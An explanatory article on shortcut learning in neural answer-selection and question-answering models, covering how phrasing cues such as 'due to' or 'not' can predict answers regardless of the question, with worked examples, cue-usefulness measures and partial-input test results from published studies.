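# Shortcut learning in answer selection: how question-answering models choose answers by phrasing cues instead of by the question

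## What is answer selection, and what does it mean to choose an answer by a shortcut?

Answer selection is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. A program receives a question and a list of candidate sentences, and has to pick the sentence that answers the question rather than write its own answer. Researchers usually build such programs by training a neural network on questions whose candidates people have already marked as correct or incorrect. The network can learn that correct answers often contain certain wording, such as "due to", and then pick a candidate because it contains that wording, even if it answers a different question. Researchers call this kind of rule a shortcut.

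Bonadiman and Moschitti (2020), in *A Study on Efficiency, Accuracy and Document Structure for Answer Sentence Selection*, state the task formally. Given a question q and candidates c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, the model assigns each candidate cᵢ a score sᵢ, and the candidate with the highest score should be the one most likely to contain the answer. Sorting the whole list by score, instead of only taking the top sentence, is called re-ranking in the search literature.

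Search engines are the most familiar use of answer selection. In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, Nogueira and Cho (2019) describe a simple question-answering system. A fast keyword method fetches perhaps a thousand documents, a slower and more accurate model scores and re-orders them, and the top ten or fifty go to a component that produces the answer. Chatbots and voice assistants need the same re-ordering step. *Open-Domain Conversational Search Assistant with Transformers* (2021) uses a re-ranker of this design in a conversational assistant, and Garg, Vu and Moschitti (2019), in *TANDA*, tested their answer selector on industrial data. Multiple-choice reading tests also involve choosing among candidate answers, typically four, given a passage and a question.

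### Datasets and scores

Research on answer selection often uses two public datasets, WikiQA and ANTIQUE. *WIKIQA* (Yang, Yih and Meek, 2015) pairs each of 3,047 questions that people typed into Bing with the sentences of a Wikipedia summary. Paid annotators marked 1,473 of the 29,258 sentences as answers. Nearly two-thirds of the questions have no correct candidate, and researchers usually drop those when they compare rankings. *ANTIQUE* (Hashemi et al., 2019) contains 2,626 questions from Yahoo! Answers that call for explanations or opinions more than facts. Annotators graded its 34,011 question-answer pairs from 1 (out of context) to 4 (convincing), and grades 3 and 4 count as correct when a score needs a yes-or-no label. About 36% of the ANTIQUE questions begin with "why", so wording that marks a reason matters more there than in most collections.

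Three scores are standard. Suppose a model ranks five candidates for one question, and the candidates in second and fifth place are correct.

- Precision at 1 is 1 if the top candidate is correct and 0 if it is not. Here it is 0.
- The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first correct candidate, here 1/2.
- Average precision takes the position of each correct candidate, works out what share of the list down to that position is correct, and averages the shares. Here the shares are 1/2 and 2/5, and their average is 0.45.

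The mean of the second figure over all test questions is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), and the mean of the third is the mean average precision (MAP). Researchers also average precision at 1 over questions when they report it for a whole test set. All three measures depend only on the order of the candidates and on the labels, not on how the model arrived at that order.

### How a transformer scores a candidate

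Most answer selectors since 2019 use a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Nogueira and Cho used BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, and later systems follow much the same steps.

The program first joins the question and one candidate into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It puts a special marker at the front and a separator between the two texts. Nogueira and Cho cut the question off at 64 tokens and the whole sequence at 512. The transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from all the other tokens into each vector, so the vector for "closed" in a candidate can reflect the word "close" in the question. After the last layer, the program keeps only the front marker's vector as a summary of the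 pair.

A final small layer turns that vector into a number. In the notation of *CoRT* (2020), slightly simplified, the score is

s = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the summary vector, w and b are weights that the model learned in training, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The program reads the result as the probability that the candidate is correct. It then starts again with the next candidate and finally sorts them all. Because each score comes from one question-candidate pair without reference to the other candidates, the literature calls this point-wise scoring, a term that *A Study of BERT for Non-Factoid Question-Answering under Passage Length Constraints* (2019) explains in the same way.

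Attention lets the model compare the candidate with the question, but nothing in the formula forces it to. If training has set the weights so that s goes up whenever the candidate contains "due to", then s goes up for every question, including questions unrelated to the candidate.

### The bridge example

An invented example shows what can go wrong. The question is "Why did the bridge close in March?", and there are three candidates:

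- Candidate A: "The ferry was cancelled due to high winds."
- Candidate B: "Inspectors had found cracks in two cables."
- Candidate C: "The bridge closed in March and reopened in June."

B is right, but to see this, a reader has to infer that cracked cables make a bridge unsafe and that someone will therefore close it. B has no "because" or "due to" in it, and it repeats none of the question's content words (words that carry meaning, unlike "the" or "in"). Real answers are often like this. Yang and colleagues found that 20.3% of the answers in WikiQA share no content word with their question. Their example is the question "How did Seminole war end?", whose answer is a sentence about Spain ceding a colony to the United States.

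A gives a reason, but for the cancellation of a ferry. The phrase "due to" is an explanatory connective, a word or phrase that marks a reason or cause. In a collection where correct answers contain such connectives more often than incorrect ones, "due to" is also a phrasing cue, a word or wording pattern in a candidate that predicts whether annotators labelled it correct, regardless of the question. C contains no such cue, but a different rule, based on word overlap, would favour it because it shares "bridge", "March" and a form of "close" with the question.

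| Rule | What the rule takes from the question | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Take the candidate with an explanatory connective | nothing | A |
| Take the candidate that shares the most words with the question | its words, without their meaning | C |
| Take the candidate that gives a reason for the closure | what it asks | B |

Of the first two rules, only word overlap uses the question, though it uses it poorly. Suppose the question changes to "Who designed the bridge?" Candidate A still contains "due to", so a rule that scores connectives gives it the same score. Candidate C now shares one content word with the question instead of three, so its overlap score falls.

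Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, make the same distinction for multiple-choice tests. One of their rules relies on the single word in the options that is most strongly tied to the label in the training data. In RACE, a widely used reading test, that word was "and", so a phrasing cue need not have anything to do with giving reasons. Their other rule picks the option with the largest share of words that also occur in the passage and question. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of "due to" in a modern sentence selector, so the bridge example illustrates a mechanism that researchers have measured with other words and in related tasks.

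### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, use the word for statistical correlations in the data that let a model score well without the knowledge the task was meant to require. The first definition is more helpful here because a dataset may contain a correlation, such as one between "due to" and correct answers, that a given model ignores. Geirhos and colleagues call the correlation itself a shortcut opportunity. A shortcut is therefore a decision rule, such as "take the candidate with an explanatory connective", that gives right answers on the usual data but fails when an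 incidental regularity of that data is absent.

The bridge question is an anti-shortcut example for this rule, meaning that following the rule gives the wrong answer. For each rule, Shinoda and colleagues divide whole datasets into examples that the shortcut solves and examples that it does not. An example can be anti-shortcut for one rule and not for another, though the overlap rule also gets the bridge question wrong. An easier invented example is "Why did the school close on Monday?", with the correct candidate "The school closed on Monday due to a burst pipe" and two wrong candidates about the school's history. Both rules select the correct answer here, and so does a model that understands the question, so a correct answer doesn't show whether a model used one of the rules or understood the question.

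### Other reasons for a wrong choice

A model that picks A may lack knowledge rather than be using a shortcut. If nothing in its training connected cracked cables with closed bridges, it cannot recognize B as relevant and has to choose among the other candidates. Yang and colleagues describe a failure of this sort. Their best system did not rank the right sentence first for "How long was I Love Lucy on the air?", although the sentence gave the dates between which the series ran on CBS. They suggest that the system needed to know that being on a television channel means being "on the air", and that two dates can answer a "how long" question. One way to distinguish ignorance from a shortcut is to reword A as "High winds stopped the ferry", which keeps nearly the same content but removes "due to". A model that relied on that phrase should now score A much lower. There is no particular reason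 to expect such a drop if the model only failed to recognize that B was relevant.

Sometimes the label is at fault. In the datasets used for *Reducing Spurious Correlations for Answer Selection by Feature Decorrelation and Language Debiasing*, Zhong, Yang and Xu (2022) found a question that asks where the first ski flying hill was built. Two candidates name Planica in Slovenia, in almost identical words, but only one is labeled "correct". A model that ranks the other one first is marked wrong even though it made no mistake. Some of these labeling problems are unavoidable. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) describes relevance judgments as opinions, and gives 60% as a commonly cited figure for the overlap between different assessors of search results.

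It can be hard to tell from a single case whether a model took a shortcut or the label is bad. Zhong and colleagues, who propose a training method called SCAN to counter such errors, show the TANDA model failing on the question "what company is cricket wireless by?" TANDA chose a sentence about Cricket Communications, which does business as Cricket Wireless, over the sentence labelled correct, which names the parent firm, Leap Wireless. They attribute the error to the matching words "cricket wireless". They may be right, but the sentence TANDA chose does name a company, and a reader could defend it as an answer.

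A good model should also have expectations about the form of an answer. An answer to a "when" question should contain some expression of time, and Zhong and colleagues count this regularity as useful common sense that a remedy should preserve. Someone who reads the bridge question likewise rightly expects a reason, which rules out C. But a model that accepts any reason at all will choose A, and a model that recognises a reason only by words like "due to" will miss B.

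### Why an ordinary test score does not settle the matter

Researchers normally split one collection at random, train on one part and test on the other, so both parts contain the same regularities in about the same proportions. Geirhos and colleagues show why this matters with a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the positions no longer matched the pattern, because it had learned the shapes' positions rather than their appearance. Testing only on pictures with the original arrangement could not have revealed this, since shape, position and even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller)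 all predict the right label there.

The same holds for sentences. Suppose a test set has 100 why-questions. In 90 of them, the correct candidate is the only one with an explanatory connective, and the other ten resemble the bridge question. A model that only looks for connectives gets 90 right, and so does a model that understands the questions but gets one in ten wrong for other reasons. Their total scores are the same, even though the first model gets none of the ten bridge-like questions right and the second should get about nine.

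Crude rules that don't use the meaning of the text can often pick a correct answer in real data. On WikiQA, Bonadiman and Moschitti found that choosing a candidate at random gives a precision at 1 (the share of questions for which the top-ranked sentence is correct) of 14.43%, and choosing the one that shares the most words with the question gives 32.51%. Always choosing the first sentence of the Wikipedia text, without using the question, gives 46.09%. Ranking by shared words and breaking ties by original order gives 56.38%.

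Trained models do much better than that. Krishnamurthy, Vu and Moschitti (2021), in *Reference-based Weak Supervision for Answer Sentence Selection using Web Data*, reported a precision at 1 of 90.1% and a MAP of 92.9% on WikiQA. The gap between 56% and 90% shows that their model did more than count shared words and prefer early sentences, but not whether it understood the text, used a larger set of subtler cues, or did some of each. A larger dataset of the same kind would not settle this either because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, adding more data does not by itself remove shortcut opportunities.

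To tell the rules apart, a tester needs examples on which they disagree, which usually means data that deliberately differ from the training data. This approach is still used for current language models. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a work on training models from preference judgments, checks whether models rely on incidental features by reversing the features' correlation with the right choice and measuring accuracy again.

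## Why do words such as "due to" predict the right answer, and when is using them legitimate?

People use "due to" and "because" to give reasons, so these phrases are likely to be more common in right answers to why-questions than in wrong ones. Researchers who built systems for such questions in the 2000s and 2010s deliberately used this pattern.

### Connectives as a deliberate feature

In *Using Syntactic Information for Improving Why-Question Answering*, Verberne, Boves and colleagues began with a search program that found a relevant answer to 73% of their test questions. For 41% of those questions, no relevant answer ranked in the top ten. They added a re-ranking step that used 31 features of the question and the candidate, and the presence of cue words was among the most important. Their later paper, *What Is Not in the Bag of Words for Why-QA?*, reported that re-ranking raised the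 mean reciprocal rank over the top 150 candidates from 0.25 to 0.34. Re-ranking also used grammatical and document structure, so the gain doesn't measure the contribution of cue words alone.

Other early systems relied on hand-written patterns. Higashinaka and Isozaki, in *Corpus-based Question Answering for why-Questions*, pointed out that such patterns miss many ways of expressing a cause and that their weights are hard to set by hand. They automatically collected causal expressions from annotated text and trained a ranker on features of those expressions. Breja and Jain (2019), in *A Survey on Why-Type Question Answering Systems*, give the ranker's mean reciprocal rank over the top five candidates as 0.305. Training removes the need to set weights by hand, but it gives a phrase a high weight if right answers in the training set contain it more often than wrong ones, whatever the reason.

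Oh, Kadowaki and colleagues (2019) used connectives less directly in *Open-Domain Why-Question Answering with Adversarial Learning to Encode Answer Texts*. They ran a cause-effect recognizer over four billion Japanese web pages to find out which things tend to cause which. The recognizer starts from seven cues, listed in their *Supplementary Materials*, including the Japanese equivalents of "because", "due to" and "as a result". It first extracts one or two consecutive sentences that contain a cue. A second step, trained on examples that people annotated, then marks where the cause and the effect begin and end.

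Of the expressions the recognizer extracted, 83.8% were correct (precision), and it found 71.1% of those it should have found (recall). Both figures measure how well it finds cause-effect statements in text, not how often a system picks the right answer. For picking the right answer, Breja and Jain list a precision at 1 of 54.8% for the 2019 system.

The web pages yielded about 100 million cause-effect expressions. From these, Oh and colleagues computed how strongly a cause word x goes with an effect word y:

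npmi(x; y) = max( log[ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ] / −log p(x, y), 0 )

Here p(x) is the share of expressions with x in the cause, p(y) is the share with y in the effect, and p(x, y) is the share with both. Suppose "magma" is in the cause of one expression in 10,000, "volcano" is in the effect of one in 10,000, and the two occur together in one in 100,000. They occur together 1,000 times as often as chance would predict, so the score is log 1,000 / log 100,000 = 0.6. The highest possible score is 1, and words that occur together no more often than chance would predict get 0.

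The ranker gives extra weight to words in a candidate that are likely causes of words in the question. This could help with the bridge question from the previous section ("Why did the bridge close in March?"). If enough web pages use connectives such as "due to" to link closures to cracks, the sentence about cracked cables scores higher, even though it contains no connective itself. The ferry sentence might also score higher, though, because high winds close bridges too.

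It is not always clear why such a system improves. Oh and colleagues also trained a component to produce a vector representing only the reason in a passage. Accuracy rose, but it also rose when they gave the component random vectors instead of the passage's words, and they left explaining this result to future work. A component meant to represent reasons can evidently help a ranker without working as its designers intended.

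### How a phrase becomes predictive

The strength of the cue depends on what share of the right candidates and what share of the wrong ones contain a connective, and better rankings don't reveal either share. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 candidates for why-questions are right, and "due to" occurs in 40% of the right candidates and 5% of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
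| With "due to" | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Without "due to" | 60 | 855 | 915 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A candidate with the phrase is right in 40 of 85 cases, or 47%, against a base rate of 10%. A candidate without it is right in only 60 of 915 cases, or 6.6%. In general, if r is the base rate, a the share of right candidates with the cue and b the share of wrong candidates with it, then

P(right | cue) = r·a / (r·a + (1 − r)·b)

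Suppose instead that the wrong candidates contain "due to" as often as the right ones do, in 40% of cases. Then 360 wrong candidates and 40 right ones contain the phrase, so a candidate with the phrase is right 10% of the time, which is the base rate. The cue has become useless only because the wrong candidates changed, and people who build a dataset have a lot of control over those. Wrong candidates from an encyclopedia page that mostly gives dates and names will seldom contain a connective, while those from answers to other why-questions often will. Testers who suspect that a model relies on a cue therefore sometimes write wrong candidates that contain it.

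Suppose each question has ten candidates, one of them right, and "due to" appears independently in each. With the original numbers, a crude program that picks the only candidate containing the phrase, and guesses when several or none contain it, will choose correctly for about 36% of the questions, compared with 10% for guessing throughout.

Most collections also contain questions that don't ask for reasons. Suppose a collection has as many who- and when-questions as why-questions, again with one right candidate in ten, and "due to" occurs in 5% of their right candidates and 5% of their wrong ones. Across the whole collection, a candidate with the phrase is then right 33% of the time. A rule that ignores the question has to use this figure for every question, although the true figure is 47% for why-questions and 10% for the others.

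A model could correct this by raising the score of candidates with "due to" only when the question begins with "why". It would then be using the question, but only its first word. It would still choose the ferry sentence for the bridge question, and even among why-questions, 45 of the 85 candidates with "due to" are wrong.

### Measuring how useful a cue is

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) defined three measures of how useful a cue is in a test with a fixed number of options. For a cue k in a test of n items with two options each, the measures are as follows.

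- Applicability, α, is the number of items in which k occurs in one option but not in the other.
- Productivity, π, is the share of those α items in which the option with k is the right one.
- Coverage, ξ, is α / n, the share of all items in which the cue separates the options.

In an invented set of ten why-questions with two candidate answers each, "due to" occurs only in the right candidate for four questions, only in the wrong candidate for one, in both for two and in neither for three. Its applicability is 5, the number of questions where it occurs in just one candidate. Its productivity π is 4/5 = 0.8, and its coverage ξ is 5/10 = 0.5. A program that follows the cue where it applies and guesses elsewhere has an expected accuracy of ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2, which is 0.65 here. Following a cue is better than guessing when its productivity exceeds the chance rate, which is one half for two candidates.

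Niven and Kao applied the measures to a test of argument comprehension. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the model has to choose the assumption, or warrant, that connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. The strongest single-word cue Niven and Kao found was "not". The last column of the table applies the accuracy formula to their figures.

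| Part of the data | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" | Accuracy from following "not" and otherwise guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 60% |
| Validation | 0.62 | 0.44 | 55% |
| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 52% |
| All | 0.61 | 0.64 | 57% |

BERT's best run reached 77% on the test items, close to the 80% average of people without training in the task. When Niven and Kao gave it only the two warrants, without the claim or the reason, its best run still reached 71%. Nobody can judge whether a warrant supports an argument without seeing the argument, so most of the apparent skill came from the wording of the warrants. "Not" alone can't explain this, because it gives only 52% on the test items. Niven and Kao also found weaker cues in common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and productive ones in pairs such as "will not". BERT relied less on "not" than simpler models did,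 and had apparently learned when to ignore it. If an answer selector has also learned a mixture of cues, deleting "due to" from a candidate may barely change the candidate's score even though the model still chooses by phrasing.

Niven and Kao also attribute BERT's remaining six points to cues. Adding only the reason to the warrants raised the best result to 75%, and adding only the claim raised it to 73%. Together, these gains equal the six points. But these figures are the best of 20 runs. The median fell from 67.5% with warrants alone to 57.4% with the reason added and 50.3% with the claim added, so the gains add up to six points only when the best runs are compared.

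Their other experiment is more convincing. For each test item, they added a copy with the opposite claim, so that the wrong warrant became the right one. Each word then appeared equally often in right and wrong warrants. BERT, trained on the original data, scored at most 53% on this set, with a median of 50.5%. They conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That is a fair description of what it learned from these 1,210 training examples, but the experiment can't show what it would have learned from data without the cues.

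### When a connective is evidence for an answer

"Due to" introduces a cause, which is what a why-question asks for. The cue "not" has no such general connection with the right warrant, since with a different claim the warrant without "not" would have been right. Sharp, Surdeanu and colleagues (2016), in *Creating Causal Embeddings for Question Answering with Minimal Supervision*, argue that a good answer must be related to the question in the relevant way, which for a causal question means as cause and effect. A connective helps identify that relation, so a rule against using any connectives would discard real evidence.

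Oh and colleagues require a passage that answers a why-question to restate the event in the question and give the reason for it. "Due to" is evidence that a sentence gives a reason, but not that the reason explains the event in the question. Further invented candidates for the bridge question show how this evidence can mislead.

| Candidate | Connective phrase | Does it answer "Why did the bridge close in March?" |
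|---|---|---|
| "The ferry was cancelled due to high winds." | yes | No, it explains another event. |
| "Ferry traffic doubled because the bridge closed in March." | yes | No, the closure is the cause here and not the effect. |
| "The bridge closed in March due to several problems." | yes | Hardly, since it doesn't name the problems. |
| "The bridge is due to reopen in June." | only in form | No, "due to" means "scheduled to" here. |
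| "Inspectors had found cracks in two cables." | no | Yes, if the reader connects cracks with closure. |

The sentence about ferry traffic is especially likely to mislead a model that relies on surface features, because it has both a phrasing cue (the connective) and word overlap ("bridge", "closed" and "March"). To reject it, a model has to work out which clause is the cause.

Real text also contains vague sentences like the one about "several problems". Oh and colleagues use the question "Why does honey last a long time?" and a passage in which one sentence uses "due to" to attribute honey's long life to three special properties. The sentences after it name the properties (acidity, low water activity and hydrogen peroxide). "Due to" is therefore a good cue for choosing this passage but a poor one for choosing a single sentence from it, because the sentence containing the phrase doesn't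 say what the properties are.

Even when a connective marks a cause, it can be hard to tell where the cause starts and stops. Sharp and colleagues wrote 13 patterns for phrases they considered unambiguous, such as "led to", and extracted 815,233 cause-effect pairs from news text and the Simple English Wikipedia. They checked about 250 pairs by hand and found some noise in roughly 44%. For instance, from a sentence about a television show with "confrontational topics that lead to fistfights", the program extracted the whole show as the cause instead of the topics. Despite this noise, a ranker that used the pairs reached a precision at 1 of 37.3% on causal questions from Yahoo! Answers, a relative improvement of 7.7% over a strong baseline.

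Labels for relations between passages also have limits, even when people assign them. In *Discourse-based answering of why-questions*, Verberne, Boves and colleagues used texts in which annotators had already marked how the passages relate to each other, so their system didn't need to spot connectives. It retrieved an answer for 53.3% of the questions, and they put the method's maximum at 58.0%. *What Is Not in the Bag of Words for Why-QA?* describes a test of this design with 336 questions about seven Wall Street Journal texts. If the method misses that many answers even with the relations marked, a system that has only the connectives is unlikely to find them the same way.

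A model can reasonably favour connectives if it can't identify what a sentence explains, just as a person skimming a page for a reason might look for "because". In the invented collection of why-questions, 47% of candidates with "due to" were right, compared with 6.6% of those without it. On data with those proportions, such a model will make fewer mistakes if it favours the phrase.

The defence holds only when the model has no better evidence. If a reader can already tell that cracks in the cables closed the bridge, "due to" adds nothing, and a sentence about a ferry doesn't explain the closure even if it contains the phrase. A model uses "due to" legitimately if the phrase helps it work out whether a sentence explains the event in question, and stops affecting its choice once other words settle that. It uses a shortcut if it still scores a sentence higher for containing "due to" after the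 question has changed to one the sentence doesn't answer.

### How language models process connectives

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of "due to" in a modern answer selector, so the evidence comes from studies of other connectives in other tasks. These suggest that models often use a connective's meaning, but do so unreliably and also rely on cruder associations.

In *When Do Discourse Markers Affect Computational Sentence Understanding?*, Li, Allein and colleagues (2023) tested nine models that turn a sentence into a single vector, including BERT. The tasks were classifying sentiment, detecting paraphrases and detecting whether two clauses had been swapped, and the study considered only one-word connectives. The models generally made more errors when a placeholder replaced the connective. Errors increased about as much for models that average the word vectors, and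 so ignore word order, as for models that take order into account.

A model that ignores word order can't tell which clause a connective such as "due to" introduces, so it must be using the connective itself as a cue. Li and colleagues found such a cue in a collection of film reviews, where 58% of the reviews containing "instead" were negative and 20% were positive. They suggest that models can use connectives as "superficial cues" rather than to work out how clauses relate.

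Another of their experiments suggests that models that use word order had also learned something about the relation. Replacing a connective with one of a different meaning, such as "because" with "but", reduced the accuracy of these models more than that of models that ignore word order. But they were still far from reliable. On the clause-swapping test, in which a model should reject sentences like "I am sick because I go to the doctor", the larger of two BERT models was wrong 29% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test mixes different connectives, so the error rate for "because" alone may differ.

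*WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) used invented words to keep models from relying on world knowledge. A model reads that someone prefers wugs to daxes because they love leafy vegetables, and has to say whether wugs are leafy vegetables. The answer is yes, but it changes to no if "love" is replaced with "hate". Of 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 13 were at least five percentage points above chance both on connectives that introduce a reason, such as "because", and on those that introduce a result, such as "therefore". Only one model, a version of Qwen 2.5 trained on a larger model's written-out reasoning, exceeded 75% on both. Instruction tuning, which trains models to follow users' requests, made no consistent difference.

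In *WUGNECTIVES*, all 17 models performed at chance on connectives of concession, such as "although", which signal that an expected consequence did not follow. Accuracy rose when real things replaced the invented ones, but it rose least for concession. An answer selector could have the same problem with a sentence like "Although inspectors had found cracks, the bridge stayed open", where a cause is present but its usual effect does not follow.

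A study with many more models supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of 5,000 language models to estimate the difficulty of items in WinoGrande, a test in which a model fills a blank with one of two nouns. Items that require a model to carry meaning across a contrast or concession were 0.6 units harder on average (95% interval 0.06 to 1.18). A model with a 50% chance of answering one item correctly has about a 36% chance on an item 0.6 units harder. For a related property, whether a contrastive word reverses the expected relationship, the difference was only 0.11 units and the interval included zero.

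Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, examined the internals of two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. They had the models fill in "able" or "unable" in pairs such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam" and the same sentence with "yet". They also included sentences whose first clause describes something bad, such as breaking rules, so that "so" would not always predict "able". Without worked examples in the prompt, Llama scored 0.96 and Mistral 0.80 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

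Bhattacharyya and Wein then ran a model on one sentence of a pair and, one layer at a time, replaced the vector at "so" or "yet" with the vector from the other sentence. This could switch the model's answer in early and middle layers, but not in later ones. Replacing the vector at the last word of the prompt began to switch Llama's answer around layer 15 of 32. They infer that the earlier layers encode the relation the connective signals, middle layers combine it with the rest of the sentence, and later layers mostly pass the decision on.

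The connective "so" pushed the models towards "able" after a positive verb and towards "unable" after a negative one, which means they were not applying a fixed rule to it. Some layers of Llama nevertheless favoured "unable" whichever word was right, and others favoured "able". A model can therefore combine a connective with its context and still have a built-in preference for one answer.

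## How well do models do when the question is removed or changed?

Each of the three candidates in the bridge example answers some question, so a person who sees them without the question can't tell which one is right. A model given only the candidates should do no better than guessing. If it does better, something in the candidates must give the answer away. Researchers call this kind of experiment a partial-input test. Niven and Kao ran one by giving BERT the warrants without the claim or the reason.

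### How a partial-input test works

In answer selection, testers usually remove the question. Reading tests also have a passage, so a model can still compare the passage with the options when only the question is removed. Some testers shorten the question or scramble words instead of removing a whole part.

What the test measures also depends on whether the tester removes the question before training or only at test time. If the question is missing from both the training and test data, the model learns to choose without it, and its accuracy shows how well the candidates alone predict the correct answer. This measures the dataset more than any model people would use. If the question is missing only at test time, the tester is examining a model that learned from complete examples. This is closer to the behaviour of interest, but the model may make mistakes just because the input is unlike its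 training data. With a large language model, the tester can avoid retraining by including a few solved examples without questions in the prompt.

The result then has to be compared with a baseline. With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time on average. If the right answers are unevenly spread across positions, always choosing the most common position does slightly better, and researchers call this score the majority baseline. The baseline may need to be higher still when the candidates are sentences from a document. On WikiQA, for example, always choosing the first sentence works far better than guessing, so a model that can see the order of the candidates could beat chance without using any phrasing cue.

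### Results for BERT and its successors

The early experiments used BERT and similar models, which are much weaker than current ones but take little compute to retrain on incomplete data. In *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*, Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues (2021) studied a test called Commonsense Explanation (Cs-Ex). Each item has a false statement, such as "He drinks apple", and three possible reasons why it makes no sense. They trained two sizes of RoBERTa, an optimized variant of BERT, on the reasons alone.

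Guessing gives 33.3% on this test. Without seeing the statements, the smaller model scored 82.1% and the larger one 85.4%. With the statements, the same kinds of model scored 87.7% and 93.8%, so seeing the statement added only six to eight points. The word "not" best predicted the right reason. In the apple item, the right reason is "Apple can not be drunk", and one of the wrong ones is "Apple cannot eat a human". A rule that looks for "not" as a separate word gets this item right only because "can not" is written as two words in the right reason and as one word in the wrong one.

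Kavumba and colleagues then divided the 2,021 test items by whether the smaller RoBERTa had solved them in all three of its runs without the statement. They called the 1,572 items it had solved easy and the other 449 hard. With the statement, the smaller model scored 95.0% on the easy items and 62.1% on the hard ones, and the larger model scored 98.0% and 79.1%. This gap suggests that the models still depended on cues even with the complete input, although the hard items may also be more difficult in other ways. The statement clearly mattered too, since 62.1% is far above guessing on items that the smaller model could not reliably solve from the reasons alone.

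*Counterfactual Variable Control for Robust and Interpretable Question Answering* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT on DREAM, which has questions about short dialogues with three options each. BERT scored 61.5% when it had the dialogue, question and options. Removing the question lowered the score by less than five points, whether the researchers removed it only at test time or from the training data as well. With the question missing only at test time, BERT still scored 24 points above guessing.

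The input still included the dialogue, however, and Yu and colleagues attribute the result to word alignment between the dialogue and the options. A model can answer many questions correctly by choosing the option that best matches what the speakers said. This cue is word overlap with the passage, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about phrasing cues such as "due to".

Another test in the same study kept the question but replaced one wrong option with the right answer to a different question about the same passage. A model that ignores the question can't tell that option from the right one, so it should get about 50% at best. BERT's accuracy fell to 47.5% on DREAM. On MCTest, a set of children's stories with four options per question, the same change lowered its accuracy only from 68.9% to 63.9%, and a model that ignored the question could hardly have scored that high. The same type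 of model can therefore neglect the question on one dataset and use it on another.

### Shortening or rewording the question

In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari trained BERT on five datasets in which the model marks the answer in a text instead of choosing from a list. At test time, they cut each question to its first half or its first word, so "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who was" or "Who". The scores below are F1 (0 to 100), which gives partial credit when the marked words overlap with the right answer. The first column of scores is for a simple rule that was not trained on the datasets. It returns the first person in the text for "who", the first date for "when", the first place for "where", and the first organization, event or work of art for "what".

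| Dataset | Simple rule | First word | First half | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 36.4 | 75.6 |
| TriviaQA | 25.2 | 31.8 | 45.8 | 58.7 |
| Natural Questions | 35.9 | 50.3 | 61.4 | 73.5 |
| QuAC | 17.2 | 22.4 | 25.2 | 33.3 |
| NewsQA | 11.3 | 26.3 | 43.6 | 60.1 |

With a single word of the question, BERT kept 68% of its score on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, but only 30% on SQuAD. The SQuAD row also shows a weakness of removing text only at test time. The simple rule, which uses only the first word of the question, beat BERT even though BERT had the same word and the same text. The incomplete question evidently disrupted BERT, which failed to use all the information that was left. Its score of 22.8 therefore understates how much the first word helps in finding the answer.

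Sen and Saffari also added "really", "definitely" or "actually" before the main verb, as in "Who really was the Norse leader". Scores fell by two to six points, even though the added word did not change the question's meaning. The models were sensitive to the exact wording of the question, although they often did not need most of it.

Han and Wang (2021), in *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, hid only one piece of information in COPA (the Choice of Plausible Alternatives). Each COPA question gives a short premise and asks which of two alternatives is its more likely cause or effect. For example, one question asks for the effect of "The accident was my fault". The right alternative is "I felt guilty" and the wrong one is "I pressed charges".

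Models for this test usually receive the question through word order: the program puts the supposed cause first and the supposed effect second. Han and Wang randomized the order at test time, so about half of the items kept the right question and half got the opposite one. They reasoned that a model that pays attention to the question should be reduced to guessing on the second half. If its normal accuracy is A, it should now score

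(A + 50%) / 2

The last column of the table applies this formula.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Question randomized | Expected if the model uses the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 69.5% | 69.0% | 59.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 86.3% | 82.8% | 68.2% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 88.0% | 80.2% | 69.0% |
| DeBERTa-large | 91.6% | 87.8% | 70.8% |
| Statistical system | 70.8% | 61.1% | 60.4% |

The four neural networks lost much less than the formula predicts. The statistical system, which uses text collected with causal templates to estimate how strongly words are linked as cause and effect, lost almost exactly the predicted amount.

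The formula may be too strict, though. Suppose someone asks for the cause of "The accident was my fault" and offers only two answers, "I felt guilty" and "I pressed charges". Neither is a cause, but a person who has to choose might well pick the first because it fits the premise better. A model that does the same has not necessarily ignored the question.

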